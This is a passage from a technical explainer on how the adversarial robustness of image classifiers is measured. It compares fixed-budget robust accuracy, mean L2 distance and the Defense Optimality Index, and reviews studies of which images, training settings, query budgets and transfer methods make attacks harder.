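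A researcher may still want the mean distance over correctly classified images, to study distance separately from accuracy. To compare two models this way, the researcher should use only the images that both classify correctly, since otherwise the two means cover different sets of images.

### The case for a fixed budget

The main public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), ranks models by robust accuracy at one budget, not by distance. The budget is 0.5 for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. RobustBench's original ImageNet leaderboard covers L∞ attacks but not L2. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, gives an L2 budget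 of 3.0 for ImageNet's much larger images.

Testing at a fixed budget can take less computation because AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, whereas a minimum-norm attack keeps searching. In L2 tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack needed 372 queries per image on an ImageNet model that kept 2.2% accuracy, but 7,006 on a CIFAR-10 model that kept 71.1%. This advantage disappears if researchers repeat the attack at many budgets to get the whole curve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reduces this work with a binary search for the smallest successful budget on each image. Ten rounds narrow the search range to about a thousandth of its original width.

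A common standard also makes weak tests harder to publish. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 defended models, 43 trained against L∞ attacks and six against L2. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. The reductions for the six L2 models were smaller, between 0.09 and 6.79 points.

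Finally, a budget makes a claim of robustness specific enough for others to disprove. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims to resist L2 attacks of size 1.5 or less. An attacker can refute this claim by finding adversarial examples within 1.5, but examples found under a different norm do not count against it. A mean distance cannot be refuted this way, because some adversarial examples can be closer than the mean. Model A's mean is 0.80, but seven of its ten distances are smaller than that.

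### The case against a fixed budget

One exact budget is hard to justify. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers, where they were chosen so that a permitted change should not alter what an image shows. That argument sets an upper limit but does not single out a value below it, because if a perturbation of 0.5 leaves the content unchanged, so does one of 0.3.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found no stated reasons for many of the usual budgets. They reviewed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of these gave results for only one budget.

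A fixed budget can also influence how developers train models. A training method can push the decision boundary just beyond the budget and achieve high robust accuracy without improving robustness to slightly larger perturbations. Risse and colleagues found a change of slope near the training budget in the L∞ curves of two models, one for MNIST and one for pictures of clothing, which they consider a possible sign of overfitting to the budget.

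The most serious problem is that robustness curves can cross, as those of models A and B do. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks under L∞ attacks. At a budget of 1/255, an adversarially trained network kept 62% accuracy and one trained with a provable bound on its loss kept 57%. At 4/255 the second network was ahead, by 43% to 32%, and at 8/255 it led by 27% to 8%. Papers commonly use budgets in this range. The researchers also proved that for any two separate sets of budgets, one can find data and two classifiers where one classifier is better throughout the first set and the other is better throughout the second.

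Scionis and colleagues found the same problem in L2 in 2026, with stronger models. In one comparison, a CIFAR-10 model trained jointly against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks kept 58.9% accuracy at the usual budget of 0.5, while a model trained against L∞ attacks alone kept 70.3%. At larger budgets, the jointly trained model was more accurate. When the researchers ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places.

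Ranks can exaggerate such changes. At a budget of 0.5, seven of the 20 defences kept between 62.2% and 66.7% accuracy, so a shift of a few points can move a model several places. At very small budgets, the ranking is also close to a ranking by ordinary accuracy. But near-ties don't explain the change in the pair above, where an 11-point deficit turned into a lead.

### The Defense Optimality Index

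Scionis and colleagues propose a score that does not require a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance among all the models in a pool, where each model's distance is the smallest that their attacks found. These largest distances describe an imaginary model that matches the best real one on every image, and its robustness curve is called the defence frontier. The Defense Optimality Index, or DOI, is

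DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier

Both areas cover budgets from zero up to the one at which the frontier reaches zero. No model's curve extends beyond that budget, so each area is a mean distance with misclassified images counted as 0. The DOI is therefore the model's mean distance divided by the frontier's, and it ranks the models in a pool in the same order as their mean distances.

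Suppose the order of the images from easy to hard is the same for models A and B, so that their sorted distances pair up image by image. The frontier's distances are then 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 3.5, with a mean of 0.86. A scores 0.80/0.86, or 93%, and B scores 52%. The image at 3.5 affects this comparison as strongly as it affects the means, and a reader can't tell from the scores that B is more robust between 0.1 and 0.5.

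On real models, the two kinds of ranking can differ widely. One CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 attacks ranked 14th of 20 by accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 (62.2%), but third by DOI (73.9%). A model trained against L∞ attacks had 70.1% accuracy at the same budget and a DOI of 58.3%. The first model's mean distance is thus about 27% larger, although it misclassifies more images under small perturbations. Scionis and colleagues advise choosing between defences partly by the perturbation sizes that matter for the intended use, which the area alone can't show.

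The index is more informative than accuracy at a fixed budget when most models' accuracy is close to zero at that budget. At an L2 budget of 3.0, five of the ten ImageNet models kept between 1.0% and 4.8% accuracy under the largest attack ensemble. Their DOI scores range from 24.1% to 41.2%, so the highest mean distance among them is 1.7 times the lowest.

A DOI score depends on which other models are in the pool. If a third model, C, mislabels the same image as A and B and has a distance of 1 on each of the other nine, the frontier's mean rises from 0.86 to 1.18. A's score then falls from 93% to 68% and B's from 52% to 38%, although neither model has changed. Both scores fall by the same factor, so A stays ahead of B. Scores from different pools are not comparable, and Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed pool so that others can score new defences against the same frontier.

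Unlike new models, better attacks can change the order of the models already ranked, because they may reduce one model's distances more than another's. The L2 rankings were the same with all three sizes of attack ensemble, but all three ensembles are weak against models that mask their gradients.

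## How did the distance come to be used as a measure of attack difficulty?

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues coined the term "adversarial distance" in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). They used it for a quick prediction, made before running an attack, of how hard an image would be to attack, and called the measured difficulty "hardness". The prediction did not involve L2 distance. In 2019, Burkard and Lagesse used "adversarial distance" for the L2 distance that an attack finds, and took a larger value to mean a more difficult attack.

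### Hardness

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using MNIST images. Their attack picks two pixels at a time and sets them to full brightness until the network outputs the wrong digit the attacker chose. They defined distortion as the percentage of pixels changed, which is the L0 count divided by the image's 784 pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32.

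Some digits were harder to reach than others. Turning another digit into a 1 took the most distortion and failed most often. Hardness combines both facts in one number, the average distortion summed over the range of success rates:

H(s, t) = ∫ D(s, t, τ) dτ

Here s is the digit in the source image, t is the target digit, τ is the success rate and D is the average distortion at that success rate. To get several success rates, the researchers ran the attack with nine different caps on the distortion, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. They then approximated the integral by joining the results with straight lines:

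H(s, t) ≈ sum over k of (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × (Dₖ + Dₖ₊₁) / 2

Suppose three caps give success rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, with average distortions of 1%, 3% and 5%. The hardness is 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.4%.

The formula understates hardness when an attack often fails, because it adds up distortion only as far as the highest success rate reached. If the same distortions gave success rates of only 20%, 40% and 60%, the hardness would fall to 1.2%, although the pair of digits would clearly be harder to attack. The effect was probably small for most pairs in the original data, where few attempts failed.

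### Adversarial distance as a prediction

Hardness takes thousands of attacks to measure. Papernot and colleagues wanted a number that a defender could compute for a single image in advance, and they took it from the first step of their own attack. That step builds a saliency map, which gives each pixel a score Sᵢ. The score is positive if brightening the pixel would raise the network's output for the target class and lower the combined output for all the other classes. Otherwise it is zero. The adversarial distance from image x to class t is the share of pixels that don't help the attacker:

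A(x, t) = 1 − (number of pixels with Sᵢ > 0) / d

If 196 of the 784 pixels have a positive score, A is 0.75. When A is near 1, the attack is expected to be hard. In practice the researchers counted pairs of pixels, as their attack does. They also proposed measuring a whole network's robustness by the smallest A over all images and targets.

A is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how far any pixel has to move. It also covers only brightening. In the four-pixel "light" or "dark" example, brightening any pixel makes the image lighter, which doesn't help an attacker who wants the label "dark", so A takes its highest possible value of 1. Yet darkening each pixel by 0.05 is enough to reach the boundary. As evidence that A predicts hardness, Papernot and colleagues show that a grid of its average values for each pair of digits resembles the grid of hardness values, but they don't report a correlation.

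### The human study and its 14.29% threshold

An altered digit is of little use to an attacker if people also read it as the wrong digit. Papernot and colleagues therefore showed MNIST images to 349 people recruited online and asked them whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. Participants named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly.

In the main test, 184 participants saw 1,707 images in which the attack had set varying numbers of pixels to full brightness. They named about 90% of the digits correctly when the distortion was at most 14.29%, or 112 of the 784 pixels. Above that, they named 71% correctly.

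Another test varied how much the attack changed each pixel. When the change was at most 0.7 of the full brightness range, participants read the altered digits about as well as the originals. At the full range, accuracy was again about 90%. The number of pixels an attack can change without confusing people therefore depends on how much it changes each one.

### How the term came to mean an L2 distance

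Researchers were already using L2 distances to describe robustness. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined a classifier's robustness as the average L2 norm of the smallest perturbations found for its training images. It called a classifier fragile if this average was much smaller than the average perturbation needed to turn one training image into another of the opposite class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) made the link to difficulty explicit. It called a network robust if adversarial examples were difficult to find, and measured this by the L2 distance to the nearest one.

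The study by Burkard and Lagesse began as Burkard's 2017 master's thesis, which Lagesse supervised. The thesis glossary defines adversarial distance as the distance between a source image and its adversarial example under some metric. The 2019 paper specifies L2 as the metric and the targeted Carlini and Wagner attack as the method. Burkard and Lagesse acknowledge that they changed Papernot's definition and that their version is closer to his hardness, since both come from attacks that were actually run.

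They give three reasons for measuring difficulty this way. The attack succeeds on every MNIST image, so its success rate can't distinguish one model from another. L2 distance is also the quantity the attack is designed to minimise, so they take a larger value to mean that the attack was more difficult. L2 distance depends only on the numerical values of the data and not on the application, so they conclude that it generalises to any dataset.

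The point about success rates applies only to an attack with no limit on distance. Within a fixed distance limit, success rates differ between models, as differences in robust accuracy show. The argument from the attack's objective is sound for comparing models under one attack, provided the attack gets about equally close to the true minimum distance on each. The claim about any dataset needs more support than the fact that the formula can be computed.

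Not every paper used the term in this new sense. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses "average adversarial distance" for a mean L2 distance, and treats it as roughly the budget at which half of the inputs withstand attack. This approximation works because the distances in its artificial dataset are all nearly equal. But *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) defines adversarial distance as an image's observed mean absolute error minus the value expected from the classifier's confidence. Unlike an L2 distance, this difference can be negative.

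### What Burkard and Lagesse measured

Burkard and Lagesse tested whether design and training choices, known as hyperparameters, make a network harder to attack. Their control was a LeNet with two convolution layers, which slide small filters over the image, and one fully connected layer of 500 units. They trained it on MNIST until it reached at least 98% accuracy. They then changed one hyperparameter at a time and trained a new network for each setting.

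The attack was too slow to run on many images for every network, so they chose one image to represent each digit. For each digit, they attacked 100 images on the control network and picked the one whose distances were closest to the average. They then attacked each of the ten chosen images with all nine wrong digits as targets, which gives 90 distances per network. The confidence setting κ was 0, so the attack searched for examples just past the boundary. Pixel values ran from −0.5 to 0.5, which gives the same distances as a 0-to-1 scale.

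Two networks trained with identical settings can still differ because training starts from random weights. To measure this variation, Burkard and Lagesse trained the control 100 times. The mean distance was 2.28, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between networks. They counted differences of three to five standard deviations as low impact, five to seven as medium and more than seven as high.

The table converts some of their results into percentages and standard deviations of the control. The control uses 5×5 filters, 2×2 pooling, a stride of 1 and no dropout, and trains with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block of a layer's output, and stride is the number of positions a filter moves at each step. Dropout on the input layer randomly blanks out a share of the pixels during training.

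| Change from the control | Mean distance | Difference | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | – | – |
| 10% input dropout | 2.37 | +4% | +3 |
| 30% input dropout | 2.51 | +10% | +8 |
| 50% input dropout | 2.63 | +15% | +12 |
| 2×2 filters | 2.05 | −10% | −8 |
| 6×6 filters | 2.26 | −1% | −1 |
| 6×6 pooling | 1.84 | −19% | −15 |
| Stride of 2 | 1.60 | −30% | −23 |
| Linear units instead of ReLU | 1.91 | −16% | −12 |
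| Adam optimiser | 2.16 | −5% | −4 |
| RMSProp optimiser | 1.98 | −13% | −10 |

With 50% dropout, the distance is about 12 standard deviations above the control, so chance variation between retrained networks is a very unlikely explanation. (The published standard deviation of 0.03 is rounded, so the difference could be anywhere from 10 to 14 standard deviations.) But the gain is only 15%. In root-mean-square terms, the attack has to change each pixel by about 24 brightness steps out of 255 instead of 21.

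A 15% gain is small next to what researchers have reported for some purpose-built defences. *DLA* (2019), which introduces a method for detecting adversarial examples, reports that attackers who had to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier needed a mean L2 distance 61.82% larger on MNIST with LeNet. It also reports that earlier defences of this type had raised the distance by only about 10%, and that attackers could still bypass them every time.

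The choice of digits also affects the distance much more than dropout does. For the control, the distance ranged from 1.21 for the easiest of the 90 pairs to 3.84 for the hardest.

Input dropout was the only change in the detailed results that clearly increased the mean distance. Burkard and Lagesse also credit ReLU units, larger filters, small pooling and SGD, but the control already had these features, and 6×6 filters did no better than the control's 5×5 filters. A network that combined the best settings, including 40% input dropout, had a mean distance of 2.58, compared with 2.57 for 40% input dropout alone.

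### How reliable are the results?

Each changed setting was tried on only one network. The 100 controls partly make up for this by showing how much the mean distance varies between training runs. Three other networks in the detailed results have the same settings as the control, and their means of 2.23, 2.25 and 2.29 are all within two standard deviations of the control's 2.28. The large effects of dropout and stride are therefore unlikely to be accidents of training, but small differences, such as the one between 2.28 and 2.26, could be due to chance. This comparison assumes that networks with other settings vary as little as the control does, which nobody checked.

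The choice of images is a bigger weakness. The attacks on all 100 controls used the same ten images, so the standard deviation of 0.03 does not include variation between images. Another picture of a 4 might respond differently to dropout. Burkard and Lagesse also chose the images because they were typical for the control network, and they may not be typical for a network with different filters. Attacking several images per digit on both the control and the dropout network would have shown whether the 15% gain holds beyond these ten images.

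The differences may have other explanations. Training continued until a network reached 98% accuracy, so a setting that slows learning may also have led to longer training. A hyperparameter could also change how close the attack gets to the minimum distance, as well as the minimum itself. All the networks were small and trained on MNIST, so the percentages may not apply to other data or larger models.

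The paper's summary table also contradicts its measurements in three places:

- It states that smaller filters increase the distance, but the mean rises steadily from 2.05 with 2×2 filters to 2.26 with 6×6 filters.
- It states that a stride of 1 lowers the distance, but the mean is 2.28 with a stride of 1 and 1.60 with a stride of 2.
- It states that high dropout reduces the variation between pairs of digits, but the standard deviation across pairs rises from 0.92 at 10% dropout to 1.02 at 50%.

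The paper's discussion of filters and stride agrees with the measurements, so the summary entries for them are probably mistakes. A reader who relied on the summary alone would choose the wrong filter size and stride.

### Two further tests of the combined network

Burkard and Lagesse offer two more pieces of evidence that their combined network is more secure. One uses Papernot's human threshold, which they give as 14.2%. The Carlini-Wagner attack changes every pixel at least slightly, so they counted only pixels that changed by more than a set minimum, between 5% and 40% of the brightness range. With minimums above 10%, they counted more changed pixels on the combined network than on the control. They took this as a sign of security because it brought the share of changed pixels closer to Papernot's threshold.

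The threshold comes from a very different kind of perturbation, in which Papernot's attack set pixels to full brightness. Turning 112 black pixels white gives an L2 distance of √112, or 10.6, while changing the same pixels by 10% of the range gives 1.06. Both perturbations reach the threshold, but there is no reason to expect people to find them equally confusing, and Papernot's test of weaker changes suggests that they would not. For minimums of 5% and 10%, the share of changed pixels was lower on the combined network.

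In the other test, Burkard and Lagesse showed the combined network adversarial examples made for the control. With κ at 0, only 2% of them fooled it, and they concluded that the close adversarial examples no longer existed. But examples made with κ at 0 often fail on any other network, including an undefended one. They could have tested the same examples on one of the 100 retrained controls for comparison. A direct attack on the combined network still found adversarial examples for every pair, at an average distance only 13% larger than on the control.

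### Average change per pixel is a different measure

Burkard and Lagesse also considered reporting the average percentage change per pixel, but decided against it because they thought it behaves exactly like L2 distance and adds no information. Two perturbations of a four-pixel image disprove this, and a third shows that the two measures can rank perturbations in opposite orders.

| Perturbation | L2 distance | Average change per pixel |
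|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 25% |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 50% |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 40% |

The top two rows have the same L2 distance, but the second has twice the average change. The bottom row has a smaller L2 distance than the top row but a larger average change. Squaring the differences gives extra weight to large changes, whereas a plain average counts one change of 1 the same as ten changes of 0.1.

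The gap can be much wider on a real image. An L2 distance of 2.28 on MNIST could come from switching about five pixels between black and white, an average change of 0.7% per pixel, or from changing all 784 pixels by 8%.

In real attacks too, the average change per pixel (the L1 size divided by the number of pixels) can fall while the L2 distance rises. In the MNIST experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, a setting that favours changes to few pixels cut the average change from 2.9% to 1.7% but increased the L2 distance. The root-mean-square change does rise and fall with L2 distance.

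### Later studies of training choices

Lagesse also supervised a follow-up thesis, Hulderson's *Adversarial Example Resistant Hyperparameters and Deep Learning Networks* (2021). Hulderson again measured L2 distances, but on five image datasets, with LeNet and two much deeper networks, and he used Chen and colleagues' EAD attack as well as Carlini and Wagner's. He found that the structure of the hidden layers and the type of unit were important, whereas in the original study the number of hidden units had little effect and the number of fully connected layers had no effect distinguishable from chance. Greater depth helped against some attacks, while the choice of architecture mattered more against others. The useful settings found on one small network were therefore not a general guide.

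The result for optimisers has independent support. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared SGD with Adam and RMSProp, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. They used seven datasets and trained each network three times. Accuracy on unmodified data was similar across optimisers, but the SGD networks lost less accuracy under random noise and under L2 and L∞ attacks. They also had smaller Lipschitz constants, so their outputs changed less for a given change in the input. This fits Burkard and Lagesse's results, where the mean distance was 2.28 with SGD, 2.16 with Adam and 1.98 with RMSProp.

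Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, cite earlier work in which the optimiser and the architecture had very little effect on robustness. They instead studied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. They tested two kinds of attacker who cannot see inside the model. A transfer attacker makes adversarial examples using other networks and hopes they also fool the target model. A query attacker repeatedly submits images to the model and observes its outputs.

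Lowering the learning rate made a single CIFAR-10 network more accurate under the transfer attack but less accurate under the query attack. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the network had 0% accuracy under the transfer attack and 26% under the query attack at the usual rate of 0.1. At a rate of 0.0001, it had 48% under the transfer attack and 13% under the query attack, and its accuracy on unmodified images fell from 95% to 83%. Zimmer and Karame attribute these opposite effects to smoothness. An input has to be moved farther before a smoother model misclassifies it, but a smoother model's gradients are also more like those of the networks a transfer attacker uses to prepare the attack.

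## Does a larger distance mean a harder attack?

Burkard and Lagesse took a larger L2 distance to mean a more difficult attack. Whether they were right depends on what "difficult" means, and researchers use the word in at least five ways.

| What "harder" can mean | What the L2 distance shows |
|---|---|
| The attacker has to change the image more | A direct measure, apart from any overshoot by the attack |
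| The attacker has to spend more computation or queries | Some evidence, mainly for attacks that move in small steps |
| The attacker succeeds less often within a set budget | Settles the matter for one image, but an average over images does not |
| The attacker needs more access to the model | Nothing |
| The adversarial example is less likely to fool another model | Often the reverse, because longer perturbations tend to transfer better |

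For a single image, an attack that finds the minimum distance succeeds at every budget above that distance and fails at every budget below it. An average distance over many images doesn't determine the success rate at a given budget, as the crossing robustness curves of models A and B showed. The minimum distance is the same whether the attacker can read the network's weights or sees only its labels, but getting near that minimum is much harder with labels alone.

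Papers about training often use "hard" in the opposite sense. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), hard examples are those closer to the decision boundary, which are harder for the model to classify correctly and easier to attack. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) ranks training images by the model's average loss on their perturbed versions. The hardest images have the highest loss, and some are ambiguous or mislabeled. A "hard image" in this literature therefore tends to have a small adversarial distance.

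### Distance and computation

Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, define difficulty as the computation an attack needs, averaged over a family of attacks. They attacked a network that detects pedestrians in street scenes. An attack succeeded if at least one person disappeared from the network's output, and the perturbation could have an L2 size of at most 2.0. Before each attack, they estimated how far away the point of disappearance was:

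estimated distance = 2g / (b + √(b² − 2hg))

Here g is the margin, on a logarithmic scale, by which the detector's confidence exceeds its threshold. The norm of the margin's gradient is b, and the margin's curvature in the steepest direction is h. If h is zero, the formula reduces to the first-order formula, g/b. The full formula gives the exact distances, 0.31 and 0.67, for the two curved logit gaps in the earlier table that reach a boundary.

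The researchers then counted the iterations each attack needed to first succeed. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the change to the image within a set limit, almost always needed more iterations on images with larger estimated distances. The rank correlation was 0.975 on one set of street scenes and 0.922 on another. The correlations were only about 0.6 and 0.7 for a second attack, TOG, which targets the detector's confidence that an object is present.

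The PGD result is partly due to the attack's step size, which was 0.005. If every step has that L2 length, a perturbation of length 0.5 takes at least 100 steps and one of length 0.05 takes at least ten. Attacks that run for a fixed number of steps take as much computation to find a nearby adversarial example as a distant one. The choice of attack can also affect running time far more than the distance does, as the large difference between DDN and the Carlini-Wagner attack showed.

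The overlap between the two attacks is more telling. Of the fifth of images that took PGD the most iterations, 71% on one dataset and 80% on the other were also in the fifth that took TOG the most, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Some images seem to be hard to attack with either method.

### Some images are harder than others

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) measured how much an attack's success depends on the source image. They used the 19,025 ImageNet validation images (about 38% of the set) that seven networks all classified correctly. They ran three attacks on every image against each network, then checked whether the resulting images also fooled the other six. For each success, they kept the smallest perturbation that worked.

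They then drew 1,000 of the images at random and repeated the draw 10,000 times. For PGD examples made on one vision transformer and tested on a larger one, the share that transferred ranged from 38.7% to 51.2% across draws, and the mean L2 distance ranged from 6.00 to 7.01. The paper presents these gaps, 12.5 points and 1.01, as the largest possible, but its appendix has larger ones, including one of 2.9 in mean L2 distance.

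These are the extremes of 10,000 draws, so two sets would usually differ by less. If the means follow a normal distribution, the extremes are nearly eight standard deviations apart, and two typical sets of 1,000 images would differ by about 0.15. The typical difference grows as the sets shrink. With ten images each, as in Burkard and Lagesse's study, it would be ten times as large.

Part of the difference between images can be predicted without running an attack. Ozbulak and colleagues sorted the images by the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest. A ratio near 1 means that the network gave its top two classes nearly equal probabilities. The table shows PGD results for two pairs of networks, with the network that produced the examples named first.

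| Images | DenseNet-121 to VGG-16: transferred | Mean L2 | ViT-B to ViT-L: transferred | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth with the lowest ratio | 5.4% | 8.56 | 27.5% | 7.14 |
| All images | 33.6% | 6.93 | 44.7% | 6.49 |
| Tenth with the highest ratio | 75.4% | 5.06 | 72.8% | 4.98 |

In the first pair of networks, the clearest images needed perturbations that were on average 69% longer than those for the least clear images. The real gap is probably wider, because the averages include only examples that transferred, and nearly 95% of the attacks on the clearest images failed to transfer. For about half of the 19,025 images, ordinary noise or a change of contrast made at least one network mislabel the image.

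In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked for the images most resistant to attack. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr, 1,000 for each ImageNet class, and kept the 434,337 that three networks all labelled correctly. They then attacked these with PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01. Only 15,554 images, or 3.6%, kept their correct label on all three networks.

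Those three networks were used to select the images, so they would look robust on them, and testing other networks is fairer. Four networks that weren't used in the selection kept between 41% and 58% accuracy on the selected images under the same attack. One of them, VGG, kept less than 1% accuracy on random sets of ImageNet photographs. A researcher who tested a defence on the selected images could therefore credit the defence with robustness that came from the choice of images.

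In the paper, ResNet-50 kept 100% accuracy on the selected images after 20, 40 and 60 iterations of DDN. DDN has no limit on distance, so this is a sign that the attack was not working properly. Some images may also have survived PGD because the network was so confident that the attack had very little gradient to follow. Those images would be hard for PGD but not necessarily far from the decision boundary.

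The difficulty of an attack depends on the image's class as well as the individual image. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 396 had no image among the 15,554, and half of the remaining classes had seven or fewer. The target class also makes a large difference on MNIST, as Papernot and colleagues showed by scoring the hardness of each pair of digits. Ozbulak and colleagues allowed for this by switching to a new target class whenever an attack failed, up to five times.

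Images that need a larger perturbation under one attack tend to need a larger one under other attacks too. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) ranked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images by the smallest perturbation that a one-step attack needed to change their predicted label, then ranked them again with five other attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's. The rank correlations were between 0.82 and 0.95 on three networks.

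The order of the images, ranked by how large a change each needed, carried over from one attack to another, but the sizes of the changes did not. With the one-step attack, Raina and Gales counted an image as robust if it needed a change of more than 0.39 per pixel value. When they switched to PGD, they lowered that threshold to 0.10.

Weaker evidence suggests that the order also carries over between separately trained networks. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied a failure in which a network suddenly loses its robustness partway through adversarial training. The images with the smallest logit gaps tended to become vulnerable first. The order in which images became vulnerable had a rank correlation of 0.48 between two independently trained networks.

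### Distance to the true class boundary

An image can be hard to classify because it really is close to another class. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) proposes measuring this by the distance to the true class boundary, where the correct label changes, which may differ from the classifier's decision boundary. Nobody knows exactly where the true boundary is for photographs, so Kindermans and Staats built an artificial dataset in which a program can compute the correct label of any image.

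Each image is a 60×60 drawing of a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A list of hidden numbers determines the curve's shape. To estimate an image's distance from the true boundary, Kindermans and Staats used an attack to change these numbers and recomputed the correct label each time. They tried nine L2 budgets, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recorded the smallest at which the correct label changed. This gives an upper bound on the distance, measured in the hidden numbers rather than pixels.

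A network trained on 66 million drawings classified 98.75% of the test drawings correctly. Of the drawings it got wrong, 53% were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary drawings. The network's everyday mistakes were therefore mostly on drawings that are hard by a standard independent of the network.

An attack on the pixels with an L2 budget of 0.15, a root-mean-square change of less than one brightness step, cut the network's accuracy to 12.86%. The attack worked about equally well on drawings near the true boundary and far from it, so for this network, drawings that were easy to classify were not harder to attack.

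After training with random pixel noise, the network kept 92.84% accuracy under the same attack. Its remaining adversarial errors were mostly close to the true boundary, like its everyday mistakes. So how much the image itself contributes to the difficulty of an attack can depend on how the network was trained. This training may help less with photographs. Kindermans and Staats point out that an earlier test of a similar defence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was much less successful.

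### Distance against queries

The attacks discussed so far mostly assume full access to the network. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) distinguishes these from two kinds of black-box attack. In a score-based attack, the attacker can submit images and see a score for every class. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also studies the decision-based setting.

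A common decision-based method starts with an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the source image. For example, suppose the source image for the four-pixel "light" or "dark" classifier is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8). The attacker starts from an all-black image, which the classifier labels "dark", then uses binary search along the straight line between the two images to find the one closest to the source that is still labelled "dark".

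| Queries spent on the search | Distance of the closest "dark" image found |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.12 |

The measured distance falls by almost 90%, although the image and the classifier stay the same. More queries along this line bring it down to 0.11, where the line crosses the boundary. The minimum distance of 0.1 is in a slightly different direction, so the attacker needs further queries to learn which way the boundary slopes. A black-box distance reported without a query count could therefore come from almost any point on such a curve.

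*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports median L2 distances for up to 20,000 queries and summarises the curve of distance against queries by the area under it. A smaller area does not always mean a smaller final distance. Suppose one attack drops to a distance of 10 at once and stays there, while another stays at 20 for half the run and then drops to 2. The average heights of their curves are 10 and 11, so the first has the smaller area, but the second ends at one fifth of the first's distance.

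The same paper counts how many image pairs reach a 50% or 75% reduction in distance. The percentage reduction depends on the starting image as well as the attack. A fall from 80 to 20 and a fall from 40 to 10 are both 75% reductions.

Some researchers instead fix a perturbation budget and a query budget in advance. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts a score-based attack as successful only if it finds an adversarial example within both. Under this definition, a model can resist an attack even when an adversarial example exists well within the perturbation budget, if the attacker runs out of queries before finding it.

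Published comparisons don't always keep these limits equal. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) allowed its own attack up to 3,500 queries and its competitors up to 10,000. It lists the random-search Square attack with an average of 401 queries, an L2 size of 5 and a success rate of 99.8%, but its comparison mixes L2 figures that are maximums over all images with others that are averages.

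Even the number of queries may not reflect how hard an attack is to carry out. *Rewriting the Budget* considers attackers for whom some queries are riskier than others, for example because the system's response could cause them trouble. One earlier attack designed to avoid risky queries makes about 10 million queries for every 1,000 risky ones. Counting all its queries would make it look far harder than counting only the risky ones, whatever distance it reached.

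### Distance and transfer

A transfer attack prepares its examples on another network, so it needs no queries to the target. In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) studied why some attacks transfer better than others. They ran seven attacks on four ImageNet networks and tested the resulting examples on nine others. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 brightness steps out of 255.

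All the attacks had the same L∞ limit, but their L2 distances differed. PGD changed many values only a little, so its root-mean-square change was about 7 steps. For two variants with momentum, which carry over part of the previous update's direction, it was about 12, roughly 70% more. Single-step and Square attacks pushed almost every value to the limit, so their L2 distance was about 130% larger than PGD's. These attacks also transferred better than PGD, and the researchers attribute part of their advantage to the extra distance.

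Two further tests support this explanation. When Chen, Tao and colleagues changed an attack's objective to also reward larger L2 distance, transfer improved in every case. When they tuned the attacks to a root-mean-square change of 15 steps, almost all of them transferred about equally well. The second test is less decisive than it looks, because with a limit of 16 steps, a root-mean-square change of 15 leaves nearly every value close to its limit. The perturbations could therefore differ little except in whether each value went up or down.

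Ozbulak and colleagues' data show the same pattern. The table covers examples made on a large vision transformer and tested on AlexNet, and the mean sizes include only examples that transferred.

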